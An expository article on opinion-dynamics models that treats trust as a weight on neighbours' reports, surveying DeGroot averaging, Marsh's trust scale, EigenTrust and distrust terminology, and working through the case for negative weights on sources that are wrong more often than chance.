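# Trust as a weight on what agents learn from their neighbours, and the case for letting it go negative

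## How agents combine what their neighbours tell them

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how beliefs change in a group whose members repeatedly hear from one another. It grew out of social psychology in the 1950s and statistics in the 1970s. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists have since taken it up, most recently to study groups of programs built on large language models. Many of its models include a number, which researchers often call trust, for how much weight one member gives to what another tells it. The listener adopts what it hears when trust is at its highest value and ignores it when trust is 0. In some models trust can also be negative, and the listener then moves towards the opposite of what it heard. These models depart from an older, simpler one in which no weight is negative.

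### Beliefs and signals

An agent is anything in the model that holds a belief and changes it on receiving information, such as a person, a robot or a program. Its neighbours are the agents that send it signals directly. The relation can run one way, as when a newspaper columnist reaches readers but mostly does not hear from them. A signal may be a stated belief, a yes-or-no report or a piece of evidence. In the simplest model, every signal is an honest statement of the sender's belief.

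A belief is a number that records where an agent stands on one question, such as whether a certain bridge is safe. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues, 2019) lists both 0 to 1 and -1 to +1 among the scales that modellers use. On the second scale, -1 means surely false, +1 means surely true and 0 is neutral. A probability p becomes 2p - 1 on this scale, so a probability of 0.95 becomes a belief of 0.9 and 0.5 becomes 0.

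The choice of scale makes no difference to plain averaging, because averaging first and converting afterwards gives the same answer as converting first. It matters once an agent may take the opposite of a signal. On the scale from -1 to +1, multiplying 0.8 by -1 gives its opposite, -0.8, and multiplying it by 0 gives 0, which means no opinion either way. On the scale from 0 to 1, the opposite of x is 1 - x, so the opposite of 0.9 is 0.1, but multiplying 0.9 by -1 gives -0.9, which is not a probability. Multiplying by 0 is worse, because the result, 0, stands for certainty that the claim is false. An agent can therefore use a single multiplier to adopt, ignore or invert a signal only if the scale's neutral point is 0.

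### The averaging rule

The standard model is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. He had in mind a panel of experts who each hold their own probabilities and want to agree on shared ones. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) describes the procedure as decentralised, since each expert consults only a few others and possibly nobody knows the views of the whole panel.

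Every agent has a fixed list of weights, one for itself and one for each neighbour. No weight is below 0, and the weights on each agent's list sum to 1. In each round all the agents update at once, and each one replaces its belief with the weighted average of the beliefs from the round before:

new belief of agent i = the sum, over all agents j, of w(i, j) × current belief of agent j

Here w(i, j) is the weight agent i puts on agent j, and it is 0 if j is not a neighbour of i.

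For example, three agents hold beliefs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The middle agent puts a weight of 0.5 on itself, 0.3 on the first agent and 0.2 on the last. Its new belief is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.54. Proskurnikov and Tempo rewrite the same rule as a sum of pulls. The first agent's belief is 0.4 above the middle agent's and pulls it up by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The last agent's belief is 0.4 below and pulls it down by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The middle agent's belief therefore rises by 0.04, from 0.5 to 0.54.

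Under this rule, each neighbour can only pull an agent's belief towards its own. An average of several numbers cannot lie outside their range, so the highest belief in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. Three agents who start with beliefs between 0.1 and 0.9 will stay in that range however long they talk.

### When repeated averaging ends in agreement

In the lecture slides *The DeGroot Learning Model*, Wolitzky (2022) works through an example with three agents. Agent 1 weights all three agents equally. Agent 2 splits its weight evenly between itself and agent 1. Agent 3 puts three quarters of its weight on itself and one quarter on agent 2. Agent 1 starts with a belief of 1, and the other two start with 0.

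| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.347 | 0.198 |
| Limit | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |

All three agents' beliefs converge to 3/11. This limit is a weighted average of their starting beliefs, with long-run weights of 3/11 for agent 1 and 4/11 for each of the others. These weights depend only on who listens to whom and how much. Agent 1 started with a belief of 1 and the others with 0, so the average equals agent 1's weight.

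Not every group reaches consensus. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give the smallest counterexample: two agents who each put all their weight on the other, so they swap beliefs every round and never settle. Stubborn agents, who put a weight of 1 on themselves and so never change their beliefs, can also prevent consensus. If two stubborn agents hold beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, a third agent who gives equal weight to itself and each of them drifts to 0.5, whatever it believed at first.

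If every agent keeps some weight on its own belief, beliefs always settle. The agents all reach the same belief, whatever their starting beliefs, if and only if at least one agent's belief reaches all the others, directly or through intermediaries. A network with two stubborn agents doesn't meet this condition, because neither one's belief can reach the other.

If some agents put no weight on themselves, the condition needs an extra clause to exclude endless swapping. A set of agents is closed if its members all reach one another and none listens to anyone outside the set. Proskurnikov and Tempo state that the whole group agrees if and only if it contains just one closed set and that set is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its loops of listening have no common divisor greater than 1. The swapping pair fails because its only loop has length 2. Noorazar and colleagues give an equivalent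 test, that after some number of rounds at least one agent's starting belief contributes to everybody's current belief.

Golub and Jackson explain why a group usually comes to agree if everyone in it can reach everyone else. As long as beliefs differ, some agent with the lowest belief has a neighbour with a higher one, and some agent with the highest belief has a neighbour with a lower one, so the gap between the highest and lowest beliefs closes over time. Whether the group agrees depends only on which weights are above 0. The sizes of the weights affect how fast it agrees and on what value.

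Agents can agree on something false. Golub and Jackson study groups in which each agent starts with the true value plus a random error, where the errors are independent and average zero. As the group grows, its shared belief approaches the truth if and only if the long-run influence of its most influential agent shrinks to zero. If everyone listens to one agent, they all inherit that agent's error. The theorem also depends on the errors having no shared bias, which averaging would not remove.

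*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the rule describes agents that exchange sentences instead of numbers. The researchers put 20 language-model agents on a network and had them discuss subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. In the main experiments, they prompted some agents to put 80% of the weight on their own previous opinion and others to put 60%, and to divide the rest equally among their neighbours. A separate model scored each reply from -3 (against) to 3 (for), and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

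Disagreement decayed exponentially, at close to the rate predicted from the network's weights. But when Yazici and colleagues sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, the DeGroot forecast was right only 32% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Discussions of Bitcoin tended to drift towards opposition and discussions of veganism towards support, even when most agents had started on the other side. The averaging rule has no term for a leaning that agents bring with them and keep through the conversation. Agents also may not follow a weight written into a prompt, because it is only an instruction. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between the messages a network shows an agent and the influence those messages have on it.

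### Why researchers call the weights trust

The social psychologist John French published a special case of the model in 1956. He wanted to measure social power, and a link in his network meant that one person "has power over" another. The word "trust" came later. Golub and Jackson call each weight the "weight or trust" that one agent places on another's belief, and Wolitzky uses nearly the same phrase, as do Yazici and colleagues. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe the weights as a finite resource that each agent distributes between itself and others.

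The newer name rests on a statistical argument that Golub and Jackson take from earlier work by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel. Suppose each agent's starting belief is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A listener estimates each source's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the source's errors. The best estimate of the quantity is then an average that weights each source by its share of the total precision. If the middle agent in the earlier example credits itself with a precision of 5, the first agent with 3 and the last with 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. "Trust" is a fair word for these weights because they reflect how good the listener thinks each source's information is.

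The argument covers only the first round. From the second round on, an agent's neighbours repeat what they heard from others, sometimes from the agent itself, and the rule treats the repeats as new evidence. The weights also add up to a fixed total, so an agent can trust one source more only by trusting another source or itself less.

The weights in DeGroot's rule represent only trust in someone's information, which is narrower than trust in the everyday sense. Huang (2009), in *Trust*, a seminar talk on trust between strangers online, contrasts trusting a florist to deliver a bouquet with trusting a wine expert's opinion of a wine. Huang and Nicol (2013), in *Trust mechanisms for cloud computing*, call these trust in performance and trust in belief, and they count the truth of what someone says as a kind of performance. For models of learning, it is more useful to separate trust that someone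 will carry out a task from trust in their information, including the beliefs they state.

The two kinds of trust differ most clearly when they fail. A customer who expects the florist not to deliver can order elsewhere, but cannot get flowers by reversing the florist's promise. A reader who notices that a wine critic fairly regularly praises bad bottles and pans good ones can still learn from the reviews by reversing them.

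### A floor at zero

DeGroot's rule gives that reader no way to use the critic. Suppose the middle agent, with its belief of 0.5, comes to suspect that the agent at 0.1 is lying to it. The most it can do is cut that agent's weight from 0.2 to 0. If it adds the spare 0.2 to its own weight, its next belief is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. This is higher than the 0.54 it reached before, but only because the average no longer includes the low report. It would still move to 0.62 if the suspected liar had reported -1 or +1.

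Huang distinguishes distrust, which means believing the negation of what a source says, from "untrust", which means knowing too little about the source to judge. An agent that follows the averaging rule may give a weight of 0 both to a source it distrusts and to a stranger, and the difference between them then has no effect on what it believes.

The statistical argument for the weights explains why they cannot fall below 0. It bases each weight on the source's precision, which shrinks towards 0 as the source's errors grow but cannot become negative, because a variance is never negative. The worst source the argument allows for is pure noise, which an agent should ignore. The argument does not cover a source that is wrong more often than chance.

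Recent models keep trust weights at or above zero even when they describe distrust. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) lets agents revise their weights over time, partly to capture "a growing distrust of the network". An agent's weight on its neighbours may shrink while its weight on itself approaches 1, so a distrustful agent gradually stops listening to them. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) has language-model agents learn trust scores for one another. In one version, every score starts at 0.5 and changes on a random fifth of the questions. The procedure clips scores to the range from 0 to 1, so a neighbour's score cannot fall below 0 however badly the neighbour performs.

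Allowing negative weights would remove the guarantee that beliefs stay within their starting range, and the argument that the gap between the highest and lowest belief must close would no longer hold. But an agent that ignores a source whose errors follow a pattern throws away information. Should a model let the weight fall below 0, so that a distrusted neighbour's report moves the listener the other way? The listener could move towards the negative of the neighbour's belief, or away from wherever that belief lies.

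## What a trust value between -1 and +1 stands for

Since the early 1990s, researchers have used negative trust values in building agents that must decide whom to deal with. In most of this work, a negative value is a reason to avoid another agent, not to believe the opposite of what it reports. The scales also differ in their endpoints and, more awkwardly, in what zero means.

### Marsh's scale

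Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), set out what he believed to be the first account of trust precise enough to build into a program. A trust value can be any number from -1, which means complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh left out +1 because it would mean blind trust, and he thought trusting someone requires considering the evidence about them, which an agent that trusts blindly has stopped doing. He also had a doubt about -1, since it implies that nobody could be less trustworthy, and no agent has met everybody. He kept it because an agent almost always reaches complete distrust by thinking about someone's record.

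His reason for excluding +1 is weaker in a model of learning, where a value of +1 only means that the agent takes a report at face value. The agent may have excellent evidence for doing so.

Each of Marsh's agents has three kinds of trust. Basic trust is its general disposition, formed by everything that has happened to it. General trust is its trust in one particular agent. Situational trust is its trust in that agent for one particular task: Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane. The agent works it out as follows:

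situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Utility runs from -1 to +1 and measures what the agent stands to lose or gain from the task. Importance runs from 0 to 1. The agent then compares the result with a cooperation threshold, and it cooperates only if situational trust is higher:

cooperation threshold = importance × perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust)

Both formulas can go wrong when trust is negative. Suppose a job has a utility, importance and risk of 0.5 each, and the only candidate has a competence of 0.3. If the agent trusts the candidate at 0.8, situational trust is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.25 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.23, so the agent turns the candidate down. If it distrusts the candidate at -0.8, situational trust is -0.2 and the threshold is 0.25 ÷ -0.5 = -0.5. Because -0.2 is higher than -0.5, the agent hires the candidate it distrusts. Marsh recognised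 the fault. He checked the threshold formula at extreme values, marked several results as nonsensical, and suggested taking general trust back out of it.

The first formula goes wrong when the agent distrusts someone and also doesn't want the task done. Multiplying a utility of -0.5, an importance of 1 and a general trust of -0.8 gives a situational trust of +0.4. Marsh calls this behaviour Machiavellian in one chapter and "an unexpected bonus" in another, because the agent can count on a distrusted party not to carry out the task. But the decision rule treats any high enough value as a reason to cooperate, so the agent may end up helping someone it distrusts to do something it doesn't want. Marsh lists multiplication among the limitations of his scheme and recommends choosing the desired behaviour before the algebra.

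In a model of learning, the same multiplication can give the result the modeller wants. If an agent's trust in a neighbour is -0.8 and the neighbour's belief in a claim is -0.5, the product is +0.4, and the agent moves towards accepting the claim. Whether two negatives should make a positive depends on what the trust value multiplies. A belief multiplied by a negative number is another belief, which the agent can adopt, but a negative situational trust multiplied by a negative utility is no clear guide to whom the agent should work with.

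### Trust as a probability

The sociologist Diego Gambetta put trust on a scale from 0 to 1. In a 1990 essay that Marsh discusses at length, he defined an agent's trust in another as its subjective probability that the other will perform a particular action. The agent estimates this probability before it can check on the action, and in a setting where the action affects its own actions. At 0 it is sure the other will not perform the action, and at 1 it is sure the other will.

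Gambetta also had in mind a threshold that varies with the stakes. A soldier who walks about in a trench in full view of the enemy needs to be extremely confident that the other side will keep to an unspoken truce, because being wrong is far worse than lying low.

Marsh maps Gambetta's scale onto his own by turning probabilities below 0.5 into negative values and the rest into values from 0 up. Doubling the probability and subtracting 1 does this, just as it does for beliefs. Marsh's formulas don't work on Gambetta's 0-to-1 scale, though. Multiplying three favourable factors of 0.75 each would give 0.42, which falls on the distrust side of 0.5.

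The mapping also assumes that the two scales measure the same thing. In one chapter of the thesis, a trust value is the subjective probability that the trusted party will behave well. In another, it is the probability that the truster will behave as if it trusted that party. Probabilities can't be negative, so on either definition a value of -0.5 must be a rescaled probability. In a later textbook that looks back on the thesis, Marsh writes that "Trust isn't a probabilistic notion".

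Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that a number alone hides what trust is based on. In their account, trust is a structure of beliefs and goals, and the truster needs some theory of the other party's mind. This matters when a listener inverts a source, believing the opposite of what it reports. Suppose two sources each have a probability of 0.1 of reporting correctly, one because its instrument is wired backwards and the other because it wants to mislead. The number is enough for handling today's report from either, but it doesn't show that the second source might start telling the truth as soon as it learns that the listener is inverting its reports.

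Gambetta's definition fits learning if the action is giving a correct report. The probability is then the source's reliability, from which a modeller can calculate a trust value. For most users of these scales, however, the action is delivering goods or sharing a file, and a low value is only a reason for the agent to deal with someone else.

### What a score of zero means

Marsh lists several ways for an agent to arrive at a trust value of 0. It may not know the other party, or it may know them and be impartial. The two may have just met, so the agent uses its basic trust, which happens to be 0. Or the other party may have earned a positive value and then behaved badly. After storing the 0, the agent can no longer tell which of these happened.

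In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) use data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and could mark other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. They ask whether a score of 0 should mean distrust or "no opinion". They also explain why adding the same amount to every score until none is below 0 is a bad way to remove negative scores. Suppose an agent's scores are 3 for a friend, 0 for a stranger and -2 for a cheat. Adding 2 gives 5, 2 and 0, so the stranger now has positive trust that nobody gave them. If the agent then meets someone who earns a score of -50, it has to add 50 to the original scores, and the friend and the stranger end up almost level, at 53 and 50. Guha and colleagues avoid this by recording trust and distrust as separate numbers.

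EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks, simply discards negative scores. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it to help computers in such a network, known as peers, avoid others that hand out fake or corrupted files. After each download, a peer rates the sender +1 or -1, and it adds up its ratings for each sender. It then replaces every negative total with 0 and divides each total by the sum of all the totals, so that its scores add up to 1.

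| Other peer | Good downloads | Bad downloads | Total | After clipping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| C, a cheat | 1 | 21 | -20 | 0 | 0 |
| D, a stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A peer that has cheated gets the same score as a stranger, which Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge is a drawback. They accept it partly for mathematical reasons. The algorithm combines everyone's scores into one reputation for each peer by, in effect, following an imaginary visitor who moves from peer to peer, choosing each next peer with a probability equal to the score the current peer gives it. Because the scores are used as probabilities, they can't be negative.

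Treating cheats and strangers alike also fits one of the algorithm's design aims, that newcomers should get no advantage. If strangers scored higher than known cheats, a cheat could raise its score by rejoining under a new name. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes the same trick in online markets, where a seller can deliver shoddy goods, leave with the money and rejoin with a clean record.

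Clipping negative trust values to zero loses little when peers share files, because there is no useful way to reverse a corrupted song. Remembering who the cheats are would help only when no trusted peer has the file and the choice is between a cheat and a stranger. Clipping loses more when agents share beliefs. It discards a record of one correct report and 21 wrong ones on yes-or-no questions, which is informative because the opposite of each report is usually right.

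Zero can also be a baseline that isn't neutral. Karma3 Labs' *Local Trust*, a guide for developers who use EigenTrust, defines a score of 0 as the default trust that a peer would place in any random member of the network. That default might be high in a network full of honest members. The guide calls EigenTrust's approach "untrusted-by-default", and it suggests keeping a second, negative score for applications where people start out somewhat trusted. On this definition, a score below 0 means only that someone is worse than the average stranger. If average strangers are right 90% of the time, a source that is right 80% of the time would score below 0, but inverting its claims would be a mistake.

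If negative trust means treating a neighbour's report as evidence for the opposite, then zero must mean that the report carries no information, even if the average stranger's trust value is above or below zero.

Multiplying a neighbour's belief by 0 can still change an agent's own belief if the agent then includes the result in an average. Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.8 has one neighbour, whom it trusts at 0. If the agent multiplies the neighbour's belief by 0 and averages the result equally with its own belief, it ends up at 0.4, halfway to neutral. To ignore the neighbour, the agent has to leave it out of the average, as DeGroot's rule does when a weight is 0.

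### Distrust, untrust and mistrust

Trust and distrust are contraries, like hot and cold, so an agent may neither trust nor distrust someone. Marsh therefore sets two thresholds. The agent trusts the other party if the trust value is above the positive threshold and distrusts them if it is below the negative one. If the value is between the two, the other party is "not trusted".

Researchers on computational trust use "untrust" for part of this gap, where an agent has some trust in another but too little to act on. If hiring a builder requires a trust value of 0.6, a builder at 0.4 is untrusted and a builder at -0.4 is distrusted, and neither is hired. Huang uses the word for knowing too little about a source to judge it. A builder whom someone knows very well but rates at 0.4 is therefore untrusted in the first sense but not in Huang's.

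An averaging rule has no threshold, so untrust in the builder's sense has no special role in it. A source at 0.4 still moves the listener, but less than a source at 0.6 does. Untrust in Huang's sense remains a problem, because a single number can't show how much evidence it is based on.

"Mistrust" is close to a synonym of distrust in everyday English, but some researchers reserve it for trust that turns out to have been misplaced. An agent that trusts a liar at 0.9 has misplaced its trust and may not know it. Mistrust in this sense is a judgement that an earlier trust value was wrong, so it has no position of its own on the scale. Psychologists and management researchers have also tried to define these terms. Chen and Qin (2025), in *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust*, reviewed studies published from 1998 to 2024 and treat distrust as distinct from trust, mistrust and suspicion,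 with its own cognitive, emotional and behavioural mechanisms.

### Rejecting a message and inverting it

"Negative trust" also has a second meaning that does not involve multipliers. Primiero's *A Logic of Negative Trust* models agents that read messages and decide whether to accept them. Each agent has a profile, the set of statements it currently holds. If a new message is consistent with the profile, the agent trusts the message and may add it to the profile and pass it on.

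A message that contradicts the profile can lead to one of two kinds of negative trust. Suppose Alice believes a bridge is safe, and Bob tells her it is unsafe. If she distrusts the message, she rejects it and keeps her view. If she mistrusts her own earlier information, she gives up her view and accepts Bob's report. The logic allows either response, but the choice can depend on rank. An agent at the top of a hierarchy normally rejects the message, while one that hears from a superior normally revises its own view.

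Primiero's definition of distrust resembles inversion in one respect, because an agent that distrusts a message goes on to assert its negation. When Alice rejects Bob's report that the bridge is unsafe, she tells others that it is safe. But she already believed that before Bob spoke, and his report gave her no new reason to. If Alice starts with no view about the bridge, Bob's message contradicts nothing in her profile, so she is free to accept it, even if Bob is a notorious liar. An agent that inverts Bob would instead move towards believing that the bridge is safe, purely because he denied it.

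*Trust and distrust in contradictory information transmission* (Primiero, Raimondi and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of this logic to simulate a network. Sceptical agents spend extra effort checking what they receive before trusting it. Lazy agents, without checking, accept whatever fits their current knowledge and reject whatever conflicts with it. Primiero and colleagues deliberately don't specify which of two contradictory messages is true. A rejection therefore shows that two agents disagree but not how often either is wrong, and inversion depends on how often the source is wrong.

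In models of choosing partners, low trust does not lead to inversion either. In the survey by Ramchurn and colleagues, an agent with little trust in another avoids it if there is someone better, or else refuses to return its favours. From here on, "negative trust" means inversion unless stated otherwise.

### Four sources

Suppose a stranger, a coin-flipper, a biased expert and a habitual liar each report on whether particular bridges are safe. We might say we distrust all four, but they call for different treatment.

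A stranger has no record, so the right trust value depends on what the listener knows about strangers in general. Marsh's agents would use their basic trust, which can be positive or negative, and EigenTrust would give 0. If most people in the network report honestly and know about bridges, a value above 0 makes sense. The value should also change quickly once reports come in, which is hard to arrange if the agent stores only that number.

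Suppose a listener has learned that a neighbour answers each question by tossing a coin. The right trust value is exactly 0, because the answers have no connection with the bridges, and inverting them would be as useless as adopting them. A score clipped at 0 is slightly too high on average. If the listener rates each right answer +1 and each wrong answer -1, the total after ten answers averages 0 over many coin-flippers, because the negative totals cancel the positive ones. Clipping replaces the negative totals with 0 and keeps the positive ones, which raises the average to about 1.2.

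The expert is the hardest to fit. Suppose a surveyor knows a great deal about bridges but always states a belief 0.3 lower than the evidence supports. The listener can correct this perfectly by adding 0.3, but no trust value does the job:

| Belief the evidence supports | Belief the surveyor states | Multiplier that would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | -0.1 | -2 |
| -0.1 | -0.4 | 0.25 |

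Two of the three multipliers lie outside the scale, one above +1 and the other below -1. A trust value of 1 at least limits the error to 0.3. Yes-or-no reports raise a similar problem, because a single trust value gives both answers the same strength. If a cautious surveyor never passes an unsafe bridge but fails many safe ones, her "safe" is conclusive, while her "unsafe" is weak evidence.

A liar who knows the truth and always states its opposite deserves a value of -1, because the listener can recover the truth about every bridge by reversing his reports. EigenTrust would score him at 0, and Marsh's agents would in most cases refuse to deal with him. The value depends on how often he lies. If he lies about half of the bridges, chosen at random, his reports are no more informative than the coin-flipper's, however malicious he is. If he lies about a tenth of them, the listener should still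 lean towards believing him.

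## Why a reliably wrong source could deserve negative trust

Few bad sources are as consistent as the liar who always states the opposite of the truth. The general argument for inverting a source that does worse than chance has four premises:

1. A listener should move towards whichever answer a report makes more probable.
2. If a source is wrong more often than right on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, each of its reports makes the opposite answer more probable.
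3. The listener knows that the source is wrong more often than right.
4. The source will go on being wrong at the same rate, whatever the listener does with its reports.

If all four hold, the listener should move against the source, which is what a negative trust value makes it do. A listener with several sources also needs to know how their errors are related. The simplest assumption is that the errors are independent.

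### From reliability to a trust value

Suppose the answer to a question is +1 for yes or -1 for no, with both equally likely. A source with reliability p gives the right answer with probability p, whichever answer is right. The source correctly says yes in a fraction p/2 of all cases and wrongly says yes in a fraction (1 - p)/2. When a listener hears a yes, the probability that the answer is yes is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two, which is p. By the same reasoning, when the listener hears a no, the answer is no with probability p.

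On the scale from -1 to +1, the listener's new belief is the average of the two answers, weighted by their probabilities:

belief after the report = p × report + (1 - p) × (-report) = (2p - 1) × report

A source that is right with probability p gets a trust value of t = 2p - 1. This is 0.8 for a source that is right 90% of the time, 0 for one that flips a coin, and -0.8 for one that is right 10% of the time. If this last source says yes, the listener's belief becomes -0.8, which corresponds to a 10% probability of yes.

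Bonald and Combes (2016) use the same number in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*. They study platforms where many workers label items for small payments, and give each worker a value t between -1 and +1. A worker answers correctly with probability (1 + t)/2, which is the same formula rearranged.

The multiplier also works for some sources that state a belief instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a source states its honest belief with probability p and otherwise states the negative of that belief. Suppose also that its honest beliefs favour yes as often and as strongly as no. If p is 0.1 and the source states 0.6, a listener with no other information should believe 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (-0.6) = -0.48, which is -0.8 × 0.6.

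To a listener who knows which is which, a source at 0.1 is worth exactly as much as a source at 0.9. Information theory measures the worth of a report in bits, and one bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A report from a source with reliability p carries

1 + p × log2(p) + (1 - p) × log2(1 - p) bits

Swapping p and 1 - p leaves the total unchanged, so the formula gives 0.53 bits for both sources. A source that is right 60% of the time provides only 0.03 bits, far less than the source that is nearly always wrong.

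Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, build this symmetry into a score for annotators, who label data. They add an annotator's chance of labelling a true yes as yes to the chance of labelling a true no as no, subtract 1 and square the result. For someone who labels both correctly with probability p, the score is the square of 2p - 1, which is the same for p and 1 - p. Someone buying labels should therefore prefer an annotator known to flip them to one who labels at random. Raykar and Yu simulated 10 good annotators, 10 malicious ones who tended to flip the labels and 10 "spammers" who labelled at random. After 500 items, the score ranked all the good and malicious annotators, in mixed order, above all the spammers.

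### Combining several sources

The right way to combine reports starts from odds, meaning the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. On an evenly balanced question the odds start at 1. A source with reliability p says yes with probability p if the answer is yes and with probability 1 - p if it is no, so by Bayes' rule its yes multiplies the odds by p/(1 - p). Its no divides them by the same factor. If the sources err independently, the listener can apply these factors one after another, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

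log-odds of yes = the sum, over all sources, of ln(p/(1 - p)) × report

The listener should answer yes if the sum is above 0 and no if it is below. Each source's vote thus has a weight of ln(p/(1 - p)), which is negative when p is below 0.5.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, proved that when errors are independent and the starting odds are even, no other rule is right more often. Shapley and Grofman credit Nitzan and Paroush with discovering the result independently, and note that the mathematics was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives the same weights for pooling experts' predictions. A source's weight depends only on its own reliability, so it stays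 the same when other sources join or leave.

| Reliability p | Trust value 2p - 1 | Weight ln(p/(1 - p)) | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | -0.2 | -0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | -0.8 | -2.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | -0.98 | -4.60 | 0.92 |

In terms of the trust value t, the weight is ln((1 + t)/(1 - t)). It has the same sign as t, and near 0 it is almost exactly 2t. So for sources close to chance, multiplying each report by its source's trust value and adding the results gives nearly the same decisions as the best rule.

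The two weightings diverge for very good and very bad sources. Suppose a source with a 0.01 probability of being right and two sources with a 0.8 probability each all say no. With trust values as weights, the first source contributes 0.98 towards yes and the other two contribute a total of 1.2 towards no, so the listener answers no. With log-odds weights, the first source contributes 4.60 towards yes and the other two contribute a total of 2.77 towards no, so the listener answers yes. Yes has an 86% probability of being correct, so the log-odds weights give the better answer.

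One advantage of using trust values as weights is that they stay finite. By contrast, a source that has been wrong five times out of five has an estimated reliability of 0 and a log-odds weight of minus infinity, so a single report from it would overrule everyone else. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, suggest using p - 1/2, half the trust value, when track records are short. They point out that the resulting rule cannot exploit a single highly competent expert as the log-odds rule does. It also cannot exploit a single highly consistent liar that way.

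### What inversion can gain

Three sources report on whether bridges are safe. Two have a reliability of 0.6 and the third has a reliability of 0.1. If a listener ignores the third, the other two are both right 36% of the time and disagree 48% of the time. When they disagree, the listener can only toss a coin, which gives the right answer half the time. The listener is therefore right 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, no more often than if it had heard from only one of them.

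The sources' log-odds weights are 0.41, 0.41 and -2.20. The third outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to say the opposite of whatever the third source says, which makes the listener right 90% of the time. A majority vote would need about 40 independent sources, each right 60% of the time, to do as well. If the listener instead trusts all three equally and follows the majority, it is right only 41% of the time.

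The best rule can conclude that a bridge is probably unsafe even when all three sources say it is safe. The log-odds that the bridge is safe are 0.41 + 0.41 - 2.20, or about -1.39, which corresponds to a probability of only 20%.

Inverting a reliably wrong source helps less when the listener already has a good one. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority of this group is right 87.7% of the time, its best member alone is right 90%, and a weighted vote is right 92.7%. If a source with reliability 0.1 replaces one of the two best members, a weighted vote that inverts it is still right 92.7% of the time. Ignoring that source gives 90%, because the remaining source at 0.9 outweighs the three at 0.6 combined. Inversion therefore adds 2.7 percentage points, compared with 30 in the bridge example.

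A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) suggests that weights matter little when every source does better than chance. It compared a plain majority vote with a vote weighted by reliability, using twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversarial ones, the accuracy of the two rules differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. Weighting added little even with the adversaries present. In a version where annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, it added at most 0.25 points in two of the three settings and 1.6 points in the third.

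### Base rates

The calculations so far assume that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If they are not, the starting log-odds go into the sum as well. Suppose 95% of bridges are safe, so that the log-odds of "safe" start at 2.94. When the source at 0.1 says that a bridge is safe, the log-odds fall to 0.75, a probability of 68%. With negative trust, a report makes the listener less confident in what it claims, but the listener doesn't always end up believing the opposite.

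Uneven base rates also make a source's overall accuracy misleading. Suppose the cautious surveyor, who never passes an unsafe bridge, fails 60% of safe ones, and 10% of all bridges are unsafe. She is right about every unsafe bridge and 40% of the safe ones, or 46% of bridges overall. Because this is below half, reversing her verdicts would be more accurate than accepting them, and would make the listener right 54% of the time. But a listener who ignored her and called every bridge safe would be right 90% of the time.

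Inverting her would also turn her conclusive "safe" into a warning, and even her "unsafe" is evidence that a bridge is unsafe, raising the probability from 10% to about 16%. Raykar and Yu's sum, before they square it, correctly indicates that she should not be inverted. She fails every unsafe bridge and passes 40% of safe ones, so the sum is 1 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, and inversion would make sense only if it were negative. When both answers are equally likely, the sum is negative exactly when a source is right less than half the time. On other questions, a low share of correct answers does not by itself justify inverting a source.

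### Questions with more than two answers

Learning that an answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong reveals the right one, but when a question has k equally likely answers, learning that one is wrong rules out only that answer and provides log2(k/(k - 1)) bits of information. The table compares a source that is always right with one that always gives a wrong answer, chosen at random.

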